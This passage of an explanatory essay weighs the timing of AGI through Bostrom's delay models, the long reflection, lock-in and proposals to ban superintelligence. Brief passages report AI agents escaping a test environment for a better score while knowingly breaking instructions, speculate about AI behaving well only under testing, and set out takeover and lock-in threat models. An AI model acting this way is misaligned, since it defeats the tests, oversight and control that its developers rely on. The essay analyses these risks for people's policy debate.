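- In phase 2d, which has no end, it is 2%.

Suppose that AGI is five years away, that launching a system today would carry a 50% risk, and that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The risk is then 39%. In the model, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, to the end of phase 2b, and reduces the risk to 20%. The pause removes nearly half of the remaining risk, compared with less than a quarter over the previous five years. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in the model lasts between a few months and a few years.

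If a pause just before launch is much more productive than the years before it, it may make sense to hurry toward AGI and then stop. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same example, if developers could reach AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, because the world would have skipped five years of safety work.

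Whether that is a good trade depends heavily on the death rate. With Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year, someone alive today has a 68% chance of reaching a successful launch without hurrying and 72% with it. With the actual rate of about 0.75%, hurrying lowers the chance from 76% to 73%. Adding Bostrom's 3% discounting and a doubled quality of life makes the two plans about equal. The argument for a late pause still holds after this correction, but the argument for rushing to get there is much weaker. Both arguments depend on the burst of safety progress in phases 2a and 2b. Bostrom assumed the size of that burst for illustration, and there is little evidence on how fast risk really falls.

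Bostrom also thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall when AGI is near, because weaker AI could already help people make bioweapons or set off a war, while new medicines take years to reach patients. Higher death rates would shorten the best pause.

A final version of the model adds safety tests and assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Developers run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, they update their beliefs and decide whether to launch or keep working.

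Such a test can distinguish a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but not much more. If a system is equally likely to have an 80% risk or a 20% risk, passing the test once lowers the chance that it has the higher risk from 50% to 20%. If the two possible risks are 20% and 10%, passing lowers that chance only from 50% to 47%.

With tests, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than launch on a fixed date. In the example with AGI five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios they shorten the pause, because good results come early. By Bostrom's measure of value, the gains range from 0.06% to 3.6%, though he says they are small partly because he made the tests rare and crude. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often. If an AI recognized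 a test and behaved well until launch, that assumption would be wrong, and a run of passes would give false confidence.

Bostrom does not use these models to recommend a policy, because nobody controls the date of AGI and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### What a very long life is worth

The paper's risk thresholds would change little if Bostrom had assumed a life longer than 1,400 years. One commenter suspected that he had chosen the figure to make the tables interesting, and that a million years would have made immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom admitted that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". But in the timing rule for 10% progress, even an endless life raises the level of risk at which to launch only from 19.4% to 20%. With 3% discounting, an endless life raises the limit for the now-or-never choice only from 44% to 45%.

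The result changes much more if AGI extends life only a little. Even with Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, if people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the rule for 10% progress would be to wait until risk fell below 7%, which takes 20 years from a starting risk of 50%. The argument for haste therefore depends on AGI defeating ageing, or at least making life far better, soon after launch.

The argument also depends on AGI being the only way to do this. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing medicine developed without AGI could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. Another commenter complained that he models the consequences of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely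 it is. The complaint is fair, because a reader who thought a breakthrough likely within a few decades would get much longer waits than those in his main tables.

Even if AGI could provide 1,400 years of life, people may not want them. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that adds little, like pouring more water into a full cup. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years left before 70. AGI could add at most three years that count, so without any gain in quality of life it would be worth a risk of no more than 7.5%. If AGI doubled the quality of life, the limit would rise to 54%, so someone with this view could still want AGI, mainly to make their life better.

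Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but little evidence of how much a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth. The patients also weren't risking anyone else's life.

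People's feelings about a gamble can differ greatly from a calculation of expected years of life. One writer believes that AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years, but calculates that AI has raised their own life expectancy to billions of years because there is some chance of a utopia without death. The writer then imagines a button that kills them with 60% probability and sends them to that utopia with 15% probability. Pressing it is overwhelmingly the right choice if one counts expected years, but the writer would be very scared to do so.

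Suppose nothing happens in the remaining 25% of cases, and the utopia is worth k times the person's ordinary remaining life. Pressing is then better on average if 0.15k + 0.25 is more than 1, so k must be above 5. Many people who refuse may not value a billion years at five times the life they have, since they know and love their present life and can hardly imagine the other. Some may not trust the odds. Others may think that nobody should use an average to make a choice about their own death.

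Someone who refuses to press this button could still accept a high risk in launching AGI. If k is 5, the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. If k is 2, it is 50%, and if k is 1.1, meaning the person values the new life only a tenth more than the present one, it is 9%. The disagreement over Bostrom's conclusions is therefore partly about how good life after AGI would be, which no one can yet know.

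### Whose lives count, and who decides

Critics have mostly attacked the decision to count only existing people. Oliver Habryka, discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in the comments on the forum LessWrong, called this a "deeply sociopathic" basis for public decisions. He argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out if they had. Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want things the models leave out, such as for the world not to end.

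Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more plausible morality. He also argued that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than all possible future people. Another commenter pointed out that birth rates are falling and that cheap fuel keeps taking priority over climate policy. But people who put themselves first can still care somewhat about humanity's survival, and that may be enough to change the answer.

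The commenter who found the misprint tested this by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, the best wait for people who consider only themselves is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction has fallen to about 6%, from about 19% at 8 months. So in this example, even on Bostrom's assumptions, waiting a decade longer than is best for the present generation lowers its life expectancy fairly little, and a modest concern for later generations is enough to justify the wait.

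The models also assume that everyone alive would share the benefits. If only one person in a hundred received 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be about 54 years, and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 25%. If one in ten received them, the limit would still be 77%, although nine in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Other commenters noted that some outcomes are worse than death, and the models don't include these. For example, a small group that controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

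The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a heart patient decides only for themselves, while whoever launches AGI decides for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, though this is his guess and not a survey result. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

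Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. This is a reasonable defense of the models, but anyone who used them to justify a launch would still need to explain why they have the right to risk other people's lives.

Supporters of speed can reply that a delay also imposes a fatal risk on people who never agreed to it. The commenters disagreed over whether the two risks are comparable. One said that when someone dies because a cure was delayed, the disease did the harm and the delay only withheld a benefit. Another answered that someone who stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head would certainly have harmed the patient. The question matters most for a government-imposed pause, which would forcibly stop people from working on a possible cure, and less when a company chooses to hold back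 its own system.

Haggstrom's majority vote would not remove the conflict. Half the world's population is younger than about 31, and most of them could wait 20 years for a safer launch at little risk to themselves. They could easily outvote people in their eighties, few of whom would live that long.

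## The case for waiting: the long-term future and time to reflect

If people who might live in the future also matter, extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. People who take this impersonal view will usually accept a much longer wait for AGI to reduce that risk. Some of them also want humanity to spend a long time working out what it values before it does anything irreversible.

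### Why risk outweighs delay

Counting future people at first seems to favor haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, if we settled it. With 10 trillion stars and 10 billion people around each, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

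Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, all equally valuable. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that value. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth, as much as 10 million years of delay would lose. The argument works on any view that adds up the value of lives and doesn't heavily discount those in the distant future, not just on strict utilitarianism.

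Someone who counts only present people would accept a much shorter delay to reduce the risk of extinction. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. But about 80 million people also die every 15 months. If AGI would prevent all those deaths, this person would delay it by about 15 months, rather than 10 million years, to remove one percentage point of risk.

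The larger figure depends on civilization lasting a very long time after AGI. According to Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Suppose civilization still faced a 20% chance of extinction every century after a successful launch. It would last about 450 years on average, so removing one percentage point of launch risk would justify a delay of only four or five years. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if AGI, or something else, brings the other dangers close to zero. He expects aligned superintelligence to help do this, but people who think the world will always be dangerous have less reason to wait.

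### When speeding everything up gains nothing

Advancing progress by a year may not be a benefit. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines that science, the economy, institutions and morals all jump ahead by a year. He shows that whether this is good depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year earlier. If it doesn't, the jump seems to make every later year better, since life has generally been improving.

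Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life rises from 1 in the first year to 5 in the last, for a total of 15. If progress jumps ahead by a year and the end date stays the same, the five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, or 20 in total. If the end also comes a year sooner, the remaining four years are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 14 in total. Faster progress wouldn't change when an asteroid hits, but it would bring a deadly invention sooner. Ord compares bringing both progress and the end forward to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

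Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad. If humanity's last years would be ten times as good as the present, advancing progress by a year gains the value of nine present years when humanity's end date is fixed, and loses the value of one when the end also comes a year sooner. Advancing progress would then be worthwhile on average if the chance that the date is fixed were more than 10%.

If AGI could end humanity, speeding up everything, including safety research, brings the danger closer without reducing it. Likewise, a slowdown that held back safety research as much as capabilities would give people more time at today's quality of life, but AGI would be just as dangerous when it came. Waiting makes AGI safer only if safety research gets ahead of capabilities. Ord calls speeding up research selectively in this way "differential progress."

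### How long humanity should wait

Suppose safety work does continue during the wait. Let h be the yearly risk to civilization from causes other than AGI, and let launch risk P fall at a constant proportional rate r. Assume also that a successful launch ends the other dangers and that a failed one is permanent. The chance that civilization survives for t years and then launches AGI successfully is

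e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

Waiting a small fraction of a year longer, d, reduces the first factor by a share h × d and adds r × P × d to the second. The chance of success therefore rises as long as r × P is greater than h × (1 − P), which rearranges to

P > h/(h + r)

So the best time to launch is when the risk P has fallen to h/(h + r). If the background hazard h is 0.1% a year and the risk falls at a rate r of 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait is about 39 years, compared with about 9.5 years under the person-affecting rule with Bostrom's death rates.

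The two rules are nearly the same formula. On the person-affecting rule, the launch level was (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If nobody died after AGI, m₁ would be zero, leaving m₀/(m₀ + r), which is the impersonal rule with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of civilization's. Bostrom's figure for a person is 2.5%, 25 times the 0.1% used for civilization. Replacing 2.5% with the actual death rate of about 0.75% gives a person-affecting wait of about 20 years, which closes about a third of the gap between the two rules. The rest of the gap arises because the person-affecting rule counts everything that people who die before the launch would have gained from AGI, while under the impersonal rule their deaths don't affect the date, provided civilization survives to launch AGI later.

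Waiting 39 years to launch instead of 9.5 raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from about 80% to about 95%. But at today's death rate, around 1.8 billion people would die during the extra 30 years.

The best wait also depends on h, which nobody knows well. Ord cites fossil evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in a thousand per century, so a hazard of 0.1% a year would have to come almost entirely from human activity, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. *Pause For Thought* guesses that the chance of extinction or collapse within a century is more than 50%, which is equivalent to at least 0.7% a year. At 0.7%, the best wait falls from 39 years to 20, though the guess includes collapses from which society might recover. The table shows the best wait from a starting risk of 50%.

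| Rate at which launch risk falls | Hazard 0.01% a year | Hazard 0.1% a year | Hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 392 years | 170 years | No wait |
| 10% a year | 62 years | 39 years | 17 years |
| 50% a year | 16 years | 11 years | 6.5 years |

In the top right cell, the impersonal rule favors launching immediately despite a 50% chance of catastrophe, because safety progress only just keeps up with the danger of waiting. Concern for future generations therefore guarantees a long delay only if the world is fairly safe without AGI.

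This is essentially the model Binder published in 2021. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarizes it, Binder weighs state risk, which builds up while the world remains vulnerable, against transition risk, which comes from the launch itself. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success, 1 − P, equals the background hazard. In the 39-year example, that chance is about 99% at launch and growing by about 0.1% a year, the same as the hazard.

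Under the rule, the best time to launch can also differ between whoever controls AGI and everyone else. Suppose the risk from launching AGI were falling by a tenth each year. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when the risk reached about 9%. Humanity, with a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction, would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore prompt the government to launch decades too soon for humanity.

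### Trading growth against extinction

The timing rule is based on a fixed background hazard and leaves out the value of the income that AI could bring. Economists have examined both assumptions. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarizes, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a risk of extinction, with the same growth and the same risk every year. As people get richer, extra income benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so at some point the planner should stop.

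The best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income diminishes. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units, and doubling income adds 1 unit. If every further doubling also adds 1, an eightfold rise in income brings the value to 8. That would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 1 − 5/8, or about 38%, and a thousandfold rise would justify about 67%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, the eightfold rise would justify a risk of only about 26%, and no rise in income could justify more than about 29%.

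Longer lives can raise this limit, because an extra year of life can be valuable even to someone with little use for more money. If AI doubled the length of life as well as raising income eightfold, the 26% would become 63%. Jones therefore finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. But the danger in his model is constant, so a delay does not make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension allows for safety progress during a pause.

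In another group of models, growth can reduce danger. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", because it can already build technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to spend much on protecting itself. In this argument, safety is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them while survival matters as much as ever. Faster growth could bring that spending sooner and so improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

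Suppose the dangerous period lasts until people are four times as rich as today. At 2% growth, that takes about 70 years, and at a yearly risk of 0.5%, civilization has a 71% chance of getting through. At 4% growth, it takes about 35 years, so even if the yearly risk rises to 0.8%, the chance improves to 76%. Doubling the growth rate halves the time in danger, so it helps as long as the yearly risk less than doubles.

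Whether faster growth reduces the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. If society is at risk because certain weapons exist, faster growth lowers the total by shortening the time spent in that state. If each new invention carries its own risk, inventing twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but leaves the total unchanged. If hurrying also makes each invention more dangerous, faster growth makes survival less likely. Ord says a 2024 paper by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offers a promising way to represent this range of possibilities in one model.

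Launching AGI is the kind of risk that comes with an invention, so Aschenbrenner's argument supports general prosperity better than it supports a race to AGI. It could still favor building AGI soon if AGI would protect people from other dangers, but the timing rule already counts that benefit. His argument also depends on society spending more on safety as it gets richer. A company racing its rivals may not do so, since most of the harm would fall on others. In earlier work, Jones used the idea that safety is a luxury to argue that it can be best to restrain growth or redirect innovation toward saving lives.

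### The long reflection

In the examples above, safety alone would not justify waiting tens of thousands of years. Even if the only loss from delay were the billionth of the future's value each year, the rule would be to launch once the risk had fallen to one in a hundred million. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that takes about 177 years. Some philosophers propose much longer waits for a different purpose.

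Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who helped to found the effective altruism movement, want humanity to go through a "long reflection". In Ord's plan, humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it low, then reflects on what it wants, and only then tries to achieve its potential. *Long reflection*, an entry in an online reference work, lists proposed lengths from centuries to a million years. In a passage from his book *The Precipice*, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes people at that stage as "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us".

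*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early accounts of the long reflection. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He thinks this is a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, like a person taking a few minutes to choose a career. His main reason for such a debate is that thoughtful people have often been badly wrong about morality. Aristotle took ethics very seriously and still defended slavery, and our descendants may find some of our beliefs just as appalling.

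The debate would need to settle questions such as what makes a life go well, whether to spread to other stars, and how far people should redesign human biology. It might not produce a single answer. MacAskill suggests that people could compromise, with part of civilization devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss.

A pause for safety work would come before AGI and give researchers time to make AI do what people intend. The long reflection would come later, once humanity was secure, and let people decide what their goals should be. MacAskill expected people to have far more advanced technology by then, and wanted AI systems to contribute arguments while humans kept the final judgment. So someone could want both a long reflection and AGI soon. The idea supports delaying AGI only if AGI might settle humanity's future before people had a chance to reflect.

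### How AGI could settle the future early

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes permanent or nearly so. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how AGI could make this possible. Suppose one government dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever. It could do the following:

- Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
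- Give that AGI control over the robots and AI systems that serve as police and soldiers.
- Store copies in many places so that nobody could destroy them all.
- Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals.

Past rulers could not set a society's course permanently, because they died and their successors changed it. If AGI ended ageing, which is one reason people want it soon, the same people could stay in power for centuries. Forethought gives the example of Stalin making digital copies of himself and putting them in every important position. Rulers might not need to suppress dissent if they could design new minds to agree with them.

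This scenario requires alignment to succeed, at least in the sense that AI does what its owner wants. A pause that ended as soon as researchers had solved alignment could therefore end just as lock-in became possible. Solving alignment would reduce the risk of AI taking over, but it might increase the risk of a small group using AI to seize power.

Forethought expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a judgment about unprecedented events, but lock-in would matter even if it weren't very likely, because it is by definition hard to undo.

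### Would reflection work?

More thought might drive people further apart. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares people's moral views to walkers who leave the same place in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 meters but far apart after 100 miles. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone had plenty of both, someone who valued only pleasure and someone who valued getting what one wants would start to build very different worlds. In a comment on MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), Wei Dai adds that people don't agree on which arguments are better, so a longer debate wouldn't necessarily favor the truth.

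The best reply is that people may not need to agree. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a utopia by ordinary standards while another, which wants as much happiness as possible, takes the other galaxies within reach. Each could get nearly everything it wanted. This only works if people keep their bargains, nobody threatens anyone else, and each group has some resources to trade. Lock-in under a single ruler would make such trades impossible, so the possibility of trade is a reason to prevent early lock-in.

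The economist Robin Hanson makes a more damaging objection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. Small choices by many people often add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People might also grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which would cause the lock-in that the reflection was meant to avoid.

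Ord anticipates part of Hanson's objection. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* quotes passages in which he warns that a single world government could lead to totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and says he prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules. This is a good answer if the rules cover only a few acts, such as launching spacecraft to other galaxies or giving an AGI permanent control of an army, but a poor one if they must prevent every gradual change that might prove irreversible. Hanson's objection is therefore very strong against freezing society for thousands of years, but it doesn't rule out a narrow ban on irreversible acts.

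Lukas Gloor doubts that a long reflection would do much to prevent the worst suffering. He thinks such suffering is more likely in futures where events get out of control and nobody would hold a long reflection. If wise and careful people controlled the future, they would already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. Gloor accepts that leaving decisions to better-informed descendants has some value, but thinks it isn't a reason to leave today's most serious risks to them.

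AI could also make a long wait unnecessary. Forethought suggests that each person might eventually run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. MacAskill now says that with so much thinking available, the long reflection might take little calendar time. He treats it as one possible form of viatopia, his term for a society that is on track for an excellent future without having decided what that future should be.

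If AI can help people reflect, delaying AGI also delays the best tool for reflection. But people would still have to use it and care about the result. Forethought points out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way. Even good advice might not persuade anyone, a problem Forethought compares to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

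People don't need AGI to reflect on whether they want superintelligence at all. Ord told Wiblin that most of the world should seriously consider this question before anyone builds superintelligence, and that building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity thought it desirable. That debate could take years instead of millennia.

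## The case for stopping until superintelligence is shown to be safe

The best-known call to prohibit superintelligence is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It says the prohibition should last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed when it appeared. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, as well as Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

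Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement sets no end date, and it lets companies build AI that falls short of superintelligence. It is one sentence long and gives no argument. The best-known argument for such a ban is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, and Soares is its president.

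### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally, for any superintelligence that people build with methods and knowledge like today's. Developers make an AI by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's output scores well. Nobody writes goals into those numbers or can reliably read goals out of them. They therefore say that companies grow AI rather than build it.

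Supporters of stopping argue that training a system to behave well doesn't make it share its developers' goals. Their main analogy is evolution. It favored humans who passed on their genes, and the result was humans who like sweet food and sex. For most of history, those tastes led to more surviving children. Then people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the same tastes without leading to more children. An AI's goals could likewise seem to match its developers' throughout training, then diverge once it was powerful enough to have new options.

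A superintelligent AI could come into conflict with humans without hating them, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials and no interference, and few goals are best served by keeping humans alive and in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose that conflict. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, compares humans' position to that of people who had only spears and met Europeans with guns.

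Recent events support the early steps of this argument better than the later ones. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were trying to get a better score in a way nobody wanted. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. So they understood what people wanted and did something else, as the book would lead us to expect. But OpenAI could still investigate and halt some of its training, even though it took nearly two weeks to notice the breach. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that wouldn't give people that chance.

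### Why a speed limit would not satisfy them

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think this can't work for superintelligence, because all the accidents people can learn from will involve systems too weak to defeat humanity. Safety methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, and if they fail, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground and still lose to a fault they can't reach to repair.

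Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to overpower humanity, so each step forward could look as safe as the last until one was fatal. Slowing down would delay that step, but it would prevent the disaster only if researchers learned to align a superintelligence in the extra time. A speed limit lets development continue whether or not they have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare current alignment research to alchemy and don't expect a few more years to be enough.

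A supporter of pacing can reply that researchers should learn a great deal from systems just below the dangerous level, and that a serious warning could still trigger a full stop. The two sides disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones.

### The treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would halt work toward superintelligence everywhere and put the computing power needed for it under international monitoring. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. The threshold is this low because nobody knows how little computing power would be enough to build superintelligence. Better methods also keep reducing the amount needed, so they would outlaw publishing research that makes AI more efficient or powerful. Countries would enforce the treaty even against those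 that refused to sign, with military force as a last resort.

Advocates of stopping don't necessarily oppose superintelligence forever. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence some day if people could steer it, because nearly all the greatest improvements in human welfare have come from applying intelligence to problems. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time during a halt to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment.

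### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier, at AGI. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. He wants governments to block AI that has all three at human level or above. Even if researchers solved alignment, he thinks AGI could concentrate power in a few hands, put most people out of work or provoke a war between great powers. So he wants society to be able to both align and govern AGI before anyone builds it.

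His limits have four parts:

- Developers would report the computing power they used for any model above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- Governments would cap the total computing power behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations a second.
- Companies that built systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means that victims would not have to prove negligence.
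- The most dangerous systems would need strong safety guarantees before anyone developed or deployed them.

The cap on total operations limits how capable a model can become, and the cap on speed limits how fast it can run. The speed cap is high, at about the combined speed of 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023. Security features in the chips would help enforce both caps.

Liability would steer companies toward safer designs. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a modest personal assistant is general and autonomous but not very capable, so their makers would face only ordinary liability. Aguirre hopes that companies would not build full AGI until they could trust it, since their leaders would be at risk. Liability might work for disasters after which courts still function, but nobody could sue after human extinction, so the caps would have to prevent that.

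The caps would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study that found that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for general models, in five years 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today, and governments would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to hold capability constant. Aguirre accepts this, and also accepts that a computing limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low.

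He thinks people would lose surprisingly little, because AI that remains a tool could provide almost everything they want. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he writes that physics already has physicists and medicine already has doctors, so what they need is better instruments. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that if humanity waits, almost everyone will still get the benefits. That is roughly true of a ten-year wait but not of a 30-year one. About 8% of the people now alive would die within ten years, and more than a fifth would die within 30.

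Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to add later. A developer can often turn a capable, general model that only answers questions into an agent by letting it run in a loop and use other software. The gates would therefore have to control how people used such models as well as which models companies built.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would ban building or deploying either kind of system.

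The bill would also pause work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that level. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, whether or not researchers had solved alignment. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, which makes it stricter than the Statement. Scientific findings alone would not lift it, because Congress would have to change the law.

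The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".

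The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to do so.

The bill has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Some people who share the sponsors' worries think it goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, wants an AI agency and would consider a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a ban that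 is permanent and binds only the United States.

### Would the bill ban AI that is already on sale?

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the bill would make current frontier models illegal, going by its sponsors' own description of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

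Schlangen is probably right about frontier models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR thinks AI-driven research caused most of the company's recent acceleration. Lawyers could argue over what "greatly accelerate" means, but the trait of deceiving humans may cover many more systems, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

When Casar and Sanders introduced the bill in September, two months before Schlangen's article, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' summary directs the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and mentions destruction only for superintelligence. A company might therefore be able to keep selling a model after removing the forbidden capability. Removing the ability to do AI research would be difficult, because it draws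 on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Supporters would accept that description, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it will be too late to legislate after the harm. This is a good reason to ban dangerous capabilities in advance, but the bill still defines them too loosely.

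Casar now wants the next Congress to pass a narrower bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The bill would have to specify how much AI research AI itself may do, which the current bill does not, and almost any strict limit would affect how the leading labs already work.

### What could show that superintelligence is safe?

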